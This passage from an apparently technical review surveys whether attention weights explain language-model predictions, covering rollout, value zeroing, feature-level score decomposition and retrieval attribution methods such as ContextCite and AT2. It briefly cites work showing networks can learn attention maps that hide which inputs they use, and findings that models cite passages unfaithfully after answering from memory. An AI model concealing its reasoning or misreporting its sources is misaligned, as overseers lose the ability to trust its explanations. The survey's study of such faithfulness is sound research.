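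Jain and Wallace were right that very different weights can support nearly the same predictions, but by searching for alternative weights separately for each text, they considerably exaggerated how easy this is. In one favourable review, their altered map puts all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary still spreads it over several. The adversaries' weights also worked poorly in the simpler network on three of the four tasks. On anemia they worked as well as the originals, but there the adversary's weights were closer to the original weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) showed that networks can also learn attention maps that hide which inputs the networks rely on, while keeping their accuracy.

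Wiegreffe and Pinter did not conclude that attention weights are faithful. They wrote that the adversaries should concern anyone looking for the one true account of how a network links its input to its output, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The two sides were therefore closer than their titles suggest, and neither had shown that predictions generally depend on the words a heat map highlights.

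### Does the task need the weights?

To test whether the networks needed attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained new ones in which every word had the same weight. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics and from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The loss was larger for IMDB reviews, from 0.902 to 0.879, and largest for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

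In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) extended this comparison to tasks with two texts, including SNLI, where the network decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In some experiments they kept the weights uniform throughout training and testing, and in others they made them uniform only after normal training.

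| Task | Accuracy with learned weights (%) | Change with uniform weights throughout (points) | Change with uniform weights after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 |

Using uniform weights throughout training and testing shows whether a network can learn the task without attention. For a contribution map, it is more relevant whether the trained network relies on its learned weights, which can be tested by making them uniform after training. On IMDB, a new network can do almost as well without learned weights, but the existing one loses 6.3 points when its weights are made uniform. An attention layer that the task doesn't need can therefore still matter to a network that has one, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's slogan is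 too strong if "need" refers only to the task.

A model can often classify film reviews without learned weights because reviews tend to express the same opinion in several words. Suppose a review has ten words, three with a value of 2 and the rest with a value of 0, and the readout classifies the review as favourable if y is above zero. If the three words share all the weight, y is 2. Uniform weights reduce y to 0.6, but the verdict is the same.

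On SNLI, by contrast, accuracy with uniform weights is 33.9%, about chance for three classes. This is because the readout receives only the weighted sum of the premise's vectors, and the hypothesis can affect the prediction only through the weights. When the weights are uniform, the prediction can't depend on the hypothesis. The bAbI networks have the same design, so with uniform weights their answers can't depend on the question. The end-to-end memory network is different because it also sends the question directly to the readout.

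The collapse of 40 points or more therefore shows that the weights as a whole carry essential information, but not that any one weight measures how much the answer depends on its word. A heat map can still rank many words badly. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks, the correlation between the weights and the effects of removing words was only 0.23 on the one-fact bAbI questions, lower than on IMDB, even though attention matters far more on bAbI.

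The weights' reliability as a guide can also vary between versions of one task. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested an attention mechanism that helps detect fake speech. On replayed recordings, the weights correlated with the measured effects of interventions at 0.62. On synthetic or converted speech, the correlation was −0.28, which was not distinguishable from zero. The maps were numerically stable in both cases, so a user couldn't have relied on stability to tell which one to trust.

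### Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues offered a more general reason for the difference between tasks. They argued that when there is only one text, attention is "a gating unit", so its weights can't be interpreted as attention and don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. This argument doesn't apply when a question or a second text helps determine the weights, and they regard the weights in those tasks as interpretable.

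Their proof compares two formulas. A standard gate multiplies an input by σ(g(X)), where X is the text, g is a learned function and σ is the sigmoid. In a task with one text, the attention weight comes from a score that depends only on the word's own vector h_i:

s_i = c · tanh(W h_i + b)

Here c, W and b are fixed after training. If g produces these scores and we replace the sigmoid with a softmax, the gate becomes the attention layer. The change matters somewhat, because softmax weights must sum to 1, whereas sigmoid gates can all be open at once. But in both cases the network multiplies a word's vector by a number it computes from the text.

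That makes it reasonable to call the weight a gate, but the weight is still informative. No matter how the network computed α_i, it is the exact rate at which y changes with v_i, so when α_i is near zero, the word's value hardly affects y.

The claimed difference between one text and two also disappears when we explain a single answer. With a question, the score in these networks becomes

s_i = c · tanh(W₁ h_i + W₂ q)

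where the vector q represents the question. For any one question, W₂q is a fixed vector, just like b in the earlier formula. A bAbI network answering "Where is Sandra?" is therefore the same kind of gating unit as a network judging a film review. If gating made the weights useless for explaining an answer, they would be useless on bAbI too, where Vashishth and colleagues say they reflect the network's reasoning.

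Attention weights can explain a network's output even in a task with only one text. Suppose the text contains the numbers 4, 7 and 9, with a star beside the 4, and the network must report the starred number. A fixed query can learn to match stars and give the 4 nearly all the weight, whereas uniform weights would produce the average, 6.67. The attention layer is a gate by the definition above, but its map correctly shows which number the network reported.

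Diabetes diagnosis is a real task of this kind. The network reads one hospital record with a fixed query, yet uniform weights lowered the F1 score noticeably, and shuffling the weights changed positive predictions considerably. Vashishth and colleagues also found that changing the weights in BERT substantially harmed its performance, even with a single input text. They explain that their proof doesn't apply to BERT because each token attends to the others with its own query. But the result still means that the number of input texts doesn't determine whether the weights matter. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the evidence in the whole dispute comes from classifiers and may not carry over to models that generate text.

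The better explanation of the results on film reviews is that the task doesn't need precise weights, which also fits a test with human judges. Vashishth and colleagues showed the judges the three most heavily weighted words in 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones, and asked whether those words were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB, the judges found the words relevant in 84% of the texts with original weights and 12% of those with shuffled weights, but shuffling only lowered the network's accuracy from 91% to 84%. The original weights had picked out sensible words, but the network could usually make the same prediction from other words. On bAbI, shuffling lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%.

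Vashishth and colleagues saw evidence of gating in a review that read "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The network gave its largest weights to "great", "too" and "bad", although these words don't all suggest the same verdict. Softmax weights alone can't show whether a word counted for or against a favourable verdict. Working that out also requires the words' values and the readout, as in Serrano and Smith's ranking by contribution.

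## Does a map over stored vectors describe the original items?

In the recurrent networks of the 2019 experiments and in the deeper layers of a language model, each vector on a heat map is labeled with one word but may contain information from many. This is joint encoding, in which the network computes an item's key and value from other items as well as from the item itself.

### When one item's content is in another's vector

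Suppose a network reads "John took the milk. He went to the garden" and must answer who is in the garden. An early layer can copy information about John into the vector for "He", and a later read can get the answer from that vector. The map for the later read highlights "He", which correctly identifies the vector that was read, but the information in that vector came from "John".

An item's weight in the map can differ greatly from the original item's contribution to the answer. Suppose items A and B start as the numbers 2 and 8, and the encoder adds B's number to A's, so the stored values are 10 and 8. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer is 9.8. B's original number contributes 8 of that 9.8, although the map gives B a weight of only 0.1.

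| Item | Input | Value | Weight | Effect of including its vector in the read | Effect of including it in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 7.8 |

Removing B's vector from the read changes the answer by 0.2, the most that the earlier bound α_i D allows, since the two values differ by 2. Removing B from the input also removes B's number from A's value, and the answer falls to 2. A low weight therefore limits the effect of removing a stored vector, but not the effect of removing the item it is labeled with.

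If the encoder is linear, the correct multipliers are easy to write down. Let m_ji be the share of item i's input x_i that goes into value v_j, so that v_j = Σ_i m_ji x_i. Substituting this into the weighted sum gives

y = Σ_i (Σ_j α_j m_ji) x_i

The bracket sums every route from item i to the answer. It equals 0.9 for A and 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for B, so the answer is slightly more sensitive to B, even though B has a ninth of A's weight. This holds only while the weights stay fixed. An encoder can also put B's content into A's key, in which case B helps determine whether the query matches A.

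Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes its tokens. They calculated how strongly each vector responds to a small change in each input token, and converted the responses into shares. A token's median share of its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors responded more strongly to another token than to their own.

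The labels still carry some meaning. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token 1.7%, and a typical token's share of its own final vector is about six times that. A trained linear map could also identify 93% of the tokens from their last-layer vectors. Most of the information from other tokens came from nearby words, so a bright word on a BERT map is often a reasonable guide to which phrase mattered, but a much worse guide to whether that exact word did.

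### Exact zeros over vectors

Sparse attention once seemed like a way to get clearer maps, but it can give zero weight to an item that the answer depends on. Functions such as sparsemax replace the softmax and set many weights to exactly zero, so the few items left seem to be the ones the network used. In the two-item example, giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0 produces an answer of 10. Removing B from the input still reduces the answer to 2, a larger drop than with softmax weights.

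*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) tested the idea on film reviews and news posts, with recurrent and transformer encoders. For each encoded vector, it measured how widely influence was spread across the inputs, from 0 (one input has all the influence) to 1 (all inputs have equal influence). With softmax, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93. Sparsemax lowered them by at most 0.10 and in one case raised the average slightly. For recurrent networks on IMDB reviews, the score was about 0.7 with both methods. In a review of 179 tokens, that is equivalent to influence spread evenly over roughly 40 tokens, so a single non-zero weight could reflect the influence of a substantial part of the review.

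The agreement between the weights and the importance of the input words also fell as the attention became sparser. Another of the paper's results is hard to use because its conclusion contradicts the reported correlation. The paper concludes that sparser attention spreads the inputs' influence on the prediction more widely, but it reports a negative correlation between that spread and the sparsity setting, and it defines a higher setting as sparser.

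The paper calls its analysis preliminary, and results from three classification tasks may not hold for every network. But the argument from joint encoding doesn't depend on those results. A zero weight means that vector contributed nothing to that read, but the item's content may still arrive through another vector.

### Multiplying the maps

The formula for a linear encoder suggests a remedy, which is to follow every route from an input to the answer and add them up. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed doing this with the attention weights themselves, a method they called attention rollout. The weights in layer l form a table P_l, with one row for each token that reads and one column for each token it reads from. The layer also has a residual connection, which adds each token's old vector to whatever attention retrieved. Rollout gives the two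 equal shares and multiplies the results:

R = P̂_L ⋯ P̂_2 P̂_1, where P̂_l = ½(P_l + I)

I is the identity matrix, which stands for a token keeping its own vector. Each entry of R is a sum over paths of the product of the weights along each path.

Suppose that in an encoding layer A gives itself a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8, while B attends only to itself. After the averaging, A's row is 0.6 and 0.4, and B's is 0 and 1. If a separate query then reads the two vectors with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the items' shares are:

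- A: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- B: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46

B's share rises from 0.1 to 0.46, because the product now includes the path through A's vector.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They compared its attention maps with the effects of replacing each token with an unknown-word marker. The average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's weights and 0.71 for rollout, which multiplies weights across layers. The first layer's weights alone, which apply to vectors that attention hasn't mixed yet, scored 0.69. For a sentiment model, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

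The method makes strong assumptions. It assumes that a token's content moves through the network in proportion to the weights, which ignores the values. It averages the heads, although one may contribute far more than another. As Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, it also leaves out the output projections, the normalisation and the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms each token's vector separately.

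B's share of the answer depends heavily on the assumed equal split between attention and the residual connection. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the share of each token's new vector that came from other tokens and found it considerably below one half. If the encoding layer in the example kept nine-tenths of each old vector instead of half, A's row would be 0.92 and 0.08, and B's share of the answer would be 0.17 instead of 0.46.

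Another problem is that repeated multiplication tends to make the rows of R alike. Biccari and colleagues studied transformers that predict a person's age from blood and other measurements, and found that rollout's maps for different tokens became more similar as depth increased. They use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads, and warn against treating it as a faithful account of the whole model.

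*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives an extreme case with two tokens that each attend only to the other. Rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix, so after one layer both tokens have the same row, (½, ½). In a real layer, however, the first token's vector becomes x₁ + Wx₂ and the second's becomes x₂ + Wx₁, where W is the matrix that maps one token's vector to what the other receives. These sums usually differ, so the tokens can remain distinct even when their rollout rows are identical.

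Rollout is also not specific to a particular answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) observes that, in an image classifier, rollout estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest.

### Zeroing one value at a time

Value zeroing, the method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, replaces some of these assumptions with a measurement. It sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the direction of the layer's output changes, which includes the effects of the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward part. The method keeps the queries and keys unchanged so that the attention weights stay the same, whereas deleting the token would change them.

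That choice also limits what the method can find. If B's content affects the answer by making A's key match the query, zeroing B's value in the later read won't show it. Testing a single layer is also often not enough. In the two-item example, zeroing A's value in the final read takes the answer from 9.8 to 0.8, and zeroing B's takes it to 9, so A still looks far more important. B's role appears only in the encoding layer, where zeroing B's value reduces A's value from 10 to 2. The two results must be combined, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* does this with rollout, putting better numbers into the tables but multiplying them in the same way.

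| | Rollout | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Ignored | Included |
| Residual connection | Fixed at one half | As the network computes it |
| Normalisation and feed-forward part | Ignored | Included within each layer |
| Effects through keys and queries | Ignored | Ignored |
| Joining the layers | Multiplication | Multiplication, if at all |
| Opposition to the answer | Not shown | Not shown |

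The paper compared the combined scores with a removal test, again using BERT and sentences with number agreement. Value zeroing did best, with correlations of 0.26 in the original model and 0.31 after further training on the task, but even 0.31 is too low to rely on for a single sentence. Attention weights combined by rollout scored −0.10 and −0.07. The same method had reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, also on grammatical number and with a similar removal test, so a good score in one model is little reason to trust rollout in another.

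Reading the scores one layer at a time avoids the multiplication. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) used value zeroing this way to find which cue words shape the vector of a target word. It rescaled each set of scores to sum to one, which shows the cues' relative influence but hides how much the layer used context overall.

### Why did the query match that item?

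Rollout and value zeroing both take the attention weights as given. A user who sees a bright item may also want to know why the network selected it, but the weight doesn't contain that information. The weight comes from a single score, and many different properties of the query and the key could have produced the same score.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method that Anthropic developed to split the score into parts. It works as follows:

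1. **Find the features.** A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that is active when something recognisable is present, such as a colour or the name of an aunt. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite each token's vector as a sum of a few features, a fixed bias and a leftover error.
2. **Multiply out the score.** If x is the vector of the token that asks and z the vector of the token it might read from, the query is W_Q x and the key is W_K z. Their inner product is x · Wz, with W = W_Qᵀ W_K. This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when z is fixed and linear in z when x is fixed. If x contains features f_i with strengths a_i, and z contains features g_j with strengths b_j, then

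   s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i · W g_j) + terms with a bias or an error

3. **Sort the terms.** Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, and all the terms together add up to the score. The largest ones show which properties of the two tokens matched.
4. **Find the heads that matter.** For each link between a feature at one token and a feature at another in the next layer, the method calculates how much of the link each head carried. This tells the researcher which scores to explain.

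*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion and highlights the factor f_i · W g_j. This factor depends only on the trained model, up to an approximation for normalisation, whereas the feature strengths depend on the text. For example, suppose two query features have strengths of 2 and 1, and two key features have strengths of 3 and 1. If the factor is 1 for the first query feature and first key feature, −2 for the second of each, and 0 for the other pairs, the score is 2 × 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−2) = 4. A map of weights would not show that the first pair added 6 to the score or that the second subtracted 2.

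Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". They had expected it to work out the banana's colour first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two groups of heads read from "banana" when the model processes the colour word. In one group, the pairing of yellow and banana features raises the score and the pairing of red and banana features lowers it. This group passes on a signal that the statement is plausible. The other group has the signs reversed and passes on a signal that something is wrong.

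They tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one on the query side of those heads in the yellow prompt. The first group's attention to "banana" fell, the second group's rose, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. In both versions of the banana question, some heads attended strongly to "banana", so a map averaged over all heads could easily hide the difference that determines the answer.

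The selected token can also be uninformative in itself. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that read from the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" when the model processed "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian charity into the vector for "a". The pair of features that contributed most to the later head's score was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian one. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits other evidence that this head responds to places that don't belong together. So joint encoding can affect both which token a head selects and what it reads from that token, and a map over the words would not show this.

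### What the scores leave out

The method explains an item's score, but the item's weight also depends on the scores of all the other items, because the softmax compares them. An item with a score of 4 gets a weight of 0.95 if the only other item scores 1, and 0.05 if the other item scores 7. The list of feature pairs behind the 4 is the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues could also inspect the other item's list, including the pairs that lowered its score, but they had no automatic way to pick out the pairs that mattered. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can read from one kind of token if it is present, and otherwise from another, by scoring the first kind higher. Their analysis looks at one query and one key at a time, so it can't detect this kind of rule.

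A partial remedy is to break the difference between two items' scores into terms, since only differences affect the weights. Terms that are the same for both items then cancel. In ordinary attention, the product of a query feature and the key-side bias is the same for every item, so it can be the largest term in a score without affecting which item gets the most weight. But each difference compares an item with only one other, and a long text has thousands of items.

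Many models also rotate their queries and keys according to position, so part of the score depends on the tokens' positions rather than their features. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their explanation of how the model repeats a name, although they expected it to matter when the text contains several candidates. The error terms can also hide a step. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that a "correct answer" feature drew attention to the right option, but reconstruction errors prevented them from fully tracing how the model had recognised that option as correct.

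Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) avoid the autoencoder in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They collect keys that match the query in a chosen property and keys that don't, average the products of queries and keys in each group, and subtract. The difference isolates the part of the query and key vectors that carries that property. In Llama-3.1-8B, they studied heads that pick out members of a named category from a list, and exchanged this part between, for example, a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved to the animal, far more than after a random exchange of the same size, but some stayed on the fruit. The researcher has to name each property in advance, and the remaining attention suggests that the heads also use unnamed properties.

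## What do such maps show when a language model answers from retrieved passages?

When a chatbot answers from documents, a search system first finds passages that might help and places them in the model's context along with the question. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token, every attention head in every layer reads from the text so far. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so an answer of 50 tokens produces 51,200 weight maps. Most users want just one score per passage.

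That score can mean that a passage caused the model to write a statement, or that the passage supports the statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. If the model misreads a passage and writes something false, that passage caused the statement even though no passage supports it.

ContextCite estimates which sentences in the context caused the model's answer. It deletes random selections of sentences, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model whose coefficients become the sentences' scores. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. But the language model has to run again for each deletion, and the whole process must be repeated for every new answer. Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because the model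 has already computed them.

### Why the average over heads does poorly

The simplest way to score a passage from the weights is to sum the weights on its tokens and average the sums over all heads, layers and answer tokens, but this average can mislead. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of a football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. Its answer mentioned that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put large weights on those numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated words. The average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

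The average counts every head equally, whatever the head does. Suppose the model has three heads and gets its answer from passage A through the first head. The remaining weight in each row goes to other tokens.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, copies facts into the answer | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Head 2, follows word position | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Head 3, follows grammar | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.37 |

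Passage B ranks first, although it contributed nothing to the answer. *RCStat* (2025) shows a milder case in a trained model, where the best head in one layer picked out the correct number but the average over that layer also marked several unrelated tokens. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) measures attention only in selected heads for the same reason.

Long contexts add another problem, because when several passages matter to an answer, the weight spreads out among them, much as it does among copies of an item. *AttnTrace* (2025) tries to correct for this by scoring passages repeatedly in random subsets of the context, where each passage shares the weight with fewer others. It also averages only the most heavily weighted tokens in each passage, so that a long passage with one crucial phrase doesn't score too low.

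But averaging over heads may not be the main fault. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) averages the heads within each layer but keeps the layers separate, then scores each context token by its single strongest route to the answer. These scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing tokens. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the method ranked the answer word first among 12 scored words in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for another. Rollout, which adds up all routes through the layers, ranked it first in at most 13.

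For the token that held the answer, the strongest route was nearly always a single read at one layer. Averaging over layers dilutes such a read, and a score based on the average did significantly worse on eight of nine datasets. But Jin and colleagues used contexts of at most 307 tokens and one-token answers, so their method may not do as well on a long answer drawn from many passages.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

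Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's method, AT2, keeps the heads separate and learns how much to rely on each. If a_h(s) is the weight that head h puts on passage s, averaged over the answer's tokens, the passage's score is

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

The coefficients θ_h stay the same for every question. AT2 learns them in advance from the effects of removing text:

1. **Collect answers.** The model answers 2,000 training prompts.
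2. **Hide text.** For each answer, AT2 masks a random half or so of the context tokens from every head and records the new probability of a sentence in the original answer. It does this 32 times.
3. **Predict the effect.** It adds up the scores of the tokens that remain visible.
4. **Adjust the coefficients.** It changes θ to make these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the measured probabilities, expressed as log-odds.

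All the coefficients start equal, so training begins with average attention and improves on it. In the example with three heads, coefficients of 1, 0 and 0 would give passage A a score of 0.6 and passage B a score of 0.1.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the language model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software didn't save the weights and has to recompute them. Methods that remove text separately for each answer need at least 32 runs per answer to do about as well, so AT2 requires less total computation, including training, after roughly 2,000 answers.

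Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three kinds of question answering, and used it to trace a reasoning model's answers back to its written thoughts. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and roughly matched methods that repeatedly removed text for each answer. It worked well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was particularly poor. Coefficients trained on general instructions did about as well as those trained on the task itself, so they can be trained once and reused across tasks.

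The coefficients partly make up for the missing values. A head can have a large coefficient if what it retrieves usually has a large effect on the answer. But one number per head can't show when the value vector at a particular token is short or points against the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that the scores ignore interactions between tokens, and that the weights reflect every token the model might have written. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to evidence for both, although it writes only one.

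AT2 is also limited by its training objective, a correlation, which doesn't change when every prediction doubles. Training therefore rewards AT2 for ordering the effects within one answer correctly, but not for getting their size right. The answer probably depends most on the passage with the top score, but that dependence could still be very small.

The training signal also affects which heads a method favours. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they attend to passages already known to contain the evidence, which favours heads that attend to what a person would cite. AT2 instead favours heads whose weights predict the effect of removing a passage.

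The scores can be used to shorten the context. Questions in HotpotQA need facts from two passages, and most of the other passages are distractors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the model answer once, kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores, and let it answer again. Over 4,000 questions, the second answers were better than the first. AT2 improved the answers more than average attention or 32 removals per question did, and apart from writing the new answer, it took less computation than one extra run. By comparison, Yu and Ha's gates improved the ranking of evidence on HotpotQA only slightly.

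This is good evidence that AT2 is useful, but only indirect evidence that it is faithful. If a distractor had misled the model in its first answer, a faithful score would rank that distractor highly and keep it. Pruning passages by how much the model depends on them therefore helps only if the passages that influence it are mostly the right ones.

### Influence through the model's own text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. One question in MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. A model might read in a passage that Martha Coolidge directed the film, write that down, and then count the four letters in "arth". Once the name is in the model's own text, removing the passage probably would not change the count.

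When ContextCite and AT2 explain a later statement in a response, they keep the earlier part unchanged. They can therefore give the passage a low score for the final answer, even though the model might never have written "Martha" without that passage.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, a way to trace such indirect influence. CAGE can use any method that scores how much one piece of text influenced another. It applies that method to each generated sentence in turn, scoring the prompt and the sentences already written. It then sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one for each generated sentence, and uses these shares as the links of a graph.

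Suppose the model writes a sentence that takes 0.9 of its influence from passage A and 0.1 from passage B. The answer then takes 0.1 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.6 from that sentence. Scored directly, B matters three times as much as A. Following both routes gives

- A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64
- B: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

For longer chains, if the matrix A holds all the shares, the total influence is

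A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The sum is finite because influence runs only from earlier text to later text. Like rollout, this method multiplies shares along paths, but each step is text that the user can read, and the shares can come from removal tests instead of weights. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also sums paths through generated reasoning, in models that take images as well as text.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with scoring each output directly against the prompt. On school mathematics problems, they measured coverage, the proportion of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table shows two of the five base methods.

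| Base method | Scoring | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing sentences | Direct | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| | CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |
| Attention × gradients | Direct | 0.518 | 0.148 | 0.353 | 0.406 |
| | CAGE | 0.621 | 0.153 | 0.378 | 0.399 |

Coverage rose by 40% on average across all five methods. The gains were large when the base method replaced sentences, but small or absent in three of the four models when it used attention. The test was also fairly easy, because the distractor sentences just read "Unrelated sentence."

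Deletion tests are better evidence of dependence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences, starting with those given the most credit, and tracked the probability of the original output, which should fall quickly if the order is right. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main text. The average improvement was 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on MorehopQA and a task that involved repeating facts from the prompt.

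CAGE rescales the shares for each generated sentence to add up to one, so it always divides full credit for the answer among the prompt's sentences, even if the model wrote a sentence entirely from what it learned in training. It also discards negative scores, so a passage that counted against the answer looks the same as one that had no effect.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage that the model's heads attend to may change nothing if the model learned the same fact in training, just as when the passage has a duplicate. The size of the change depends on whether we measure it in probability or log-odds. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, and the passage adds 4 to the log-odds of the right one. If training favors neither answer, the passage raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 98%. If training has already supplied log-odds of 6,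 the same addition raises it only from 99.8% to just under 100%. A method that works in log-odds, as ContextCite does, would still measure the 4 if the contributions from training and the passage added up.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite, none of which uses attention weights. They fine-tuned three language models on cybersecurity texts, so that they had versions with and without this extra knowledge. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of fine-tuning. GPT-4o edited each set of six passages into one continuous document.

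The rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning. On a scale where identical rankings score 1, agreement between the two versions of a model ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. ContextCite's scores also fell after fine-tuning, which suggests that the effects of the passages and the model's memory aren't simply additive.

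Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had seen in fine-tuning. Broadly, they counted a relevant passage as known if removing it had little effect. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has already learned its contents. But if the score is meant to measure dependence on the text, it should fall when the model can answer without the text. In introducing ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated a low score as correct when an answer comes from training. The changed rankings are also hard to interpret without knowing how much fine-tuning on unrelated texts would change them.

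In practice, a low score doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant or redundant. Trinh and colleagues' results also show redundancy among the passages themselves. In the original version of the largest model, the three passages that one method ranked highest were enough to recover all the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the remaining passages could supply much of the same help.

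Attention-based scores could fail in the opposite direction. AT2 gives a passage the same score whenever the heads give it the same weights, whether or not the answer would change without it. AT2 will therefore overstate how much the answer depends on passages whose content the model learned in training, unless the heads give those passages less weight. Running the model once with no passages would reveal many of these cases.

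Another approach is to look for the source of an answer in the model's internal states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to detect from these states whether a model was recalling a name or reading it from the context. Their best classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.96, compared with at most 0.68 for classifiers given only the text. But in the training examples, the name was either in the passage or, as far as their tests could show, in the model's memory, never both. The result shows that recalling and reading produce different internal states, but not how the classifiers would label a name that the model could either recall or read.

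A model's own citations can also be misleading, because the model can produce an answer from prior knowledge and then cite a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested this by copying a statement that a model had cited into another document. When that document was relevant but previously uncited, the model cited it 57% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, since the document now did contain the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control and still found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not reduce the rate.

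### Auditing clinical summaries

Doctors who use a model to summarise a consultation or a scan need to check each sentence against the record. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use attention weights to show doctors where to look. Their system, ClinTrace, averages the weights over all heads and layers and assigns each generated token to the source sentence with the most weight. For each summary sentence, it then cites every source sentence to which enough of the summary sentence's tokens are assigned. ClinTrace also gives each summary sentence a groundedness score, based on how much weight its tokens put on their assigned sources, and flags low-scoring sentences for review.

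The test used 3,265 doctor–patient dialogues and radiology reports. The first two rows of the table give results for text-only records. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a supported sentence above one that isn't fully supported, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

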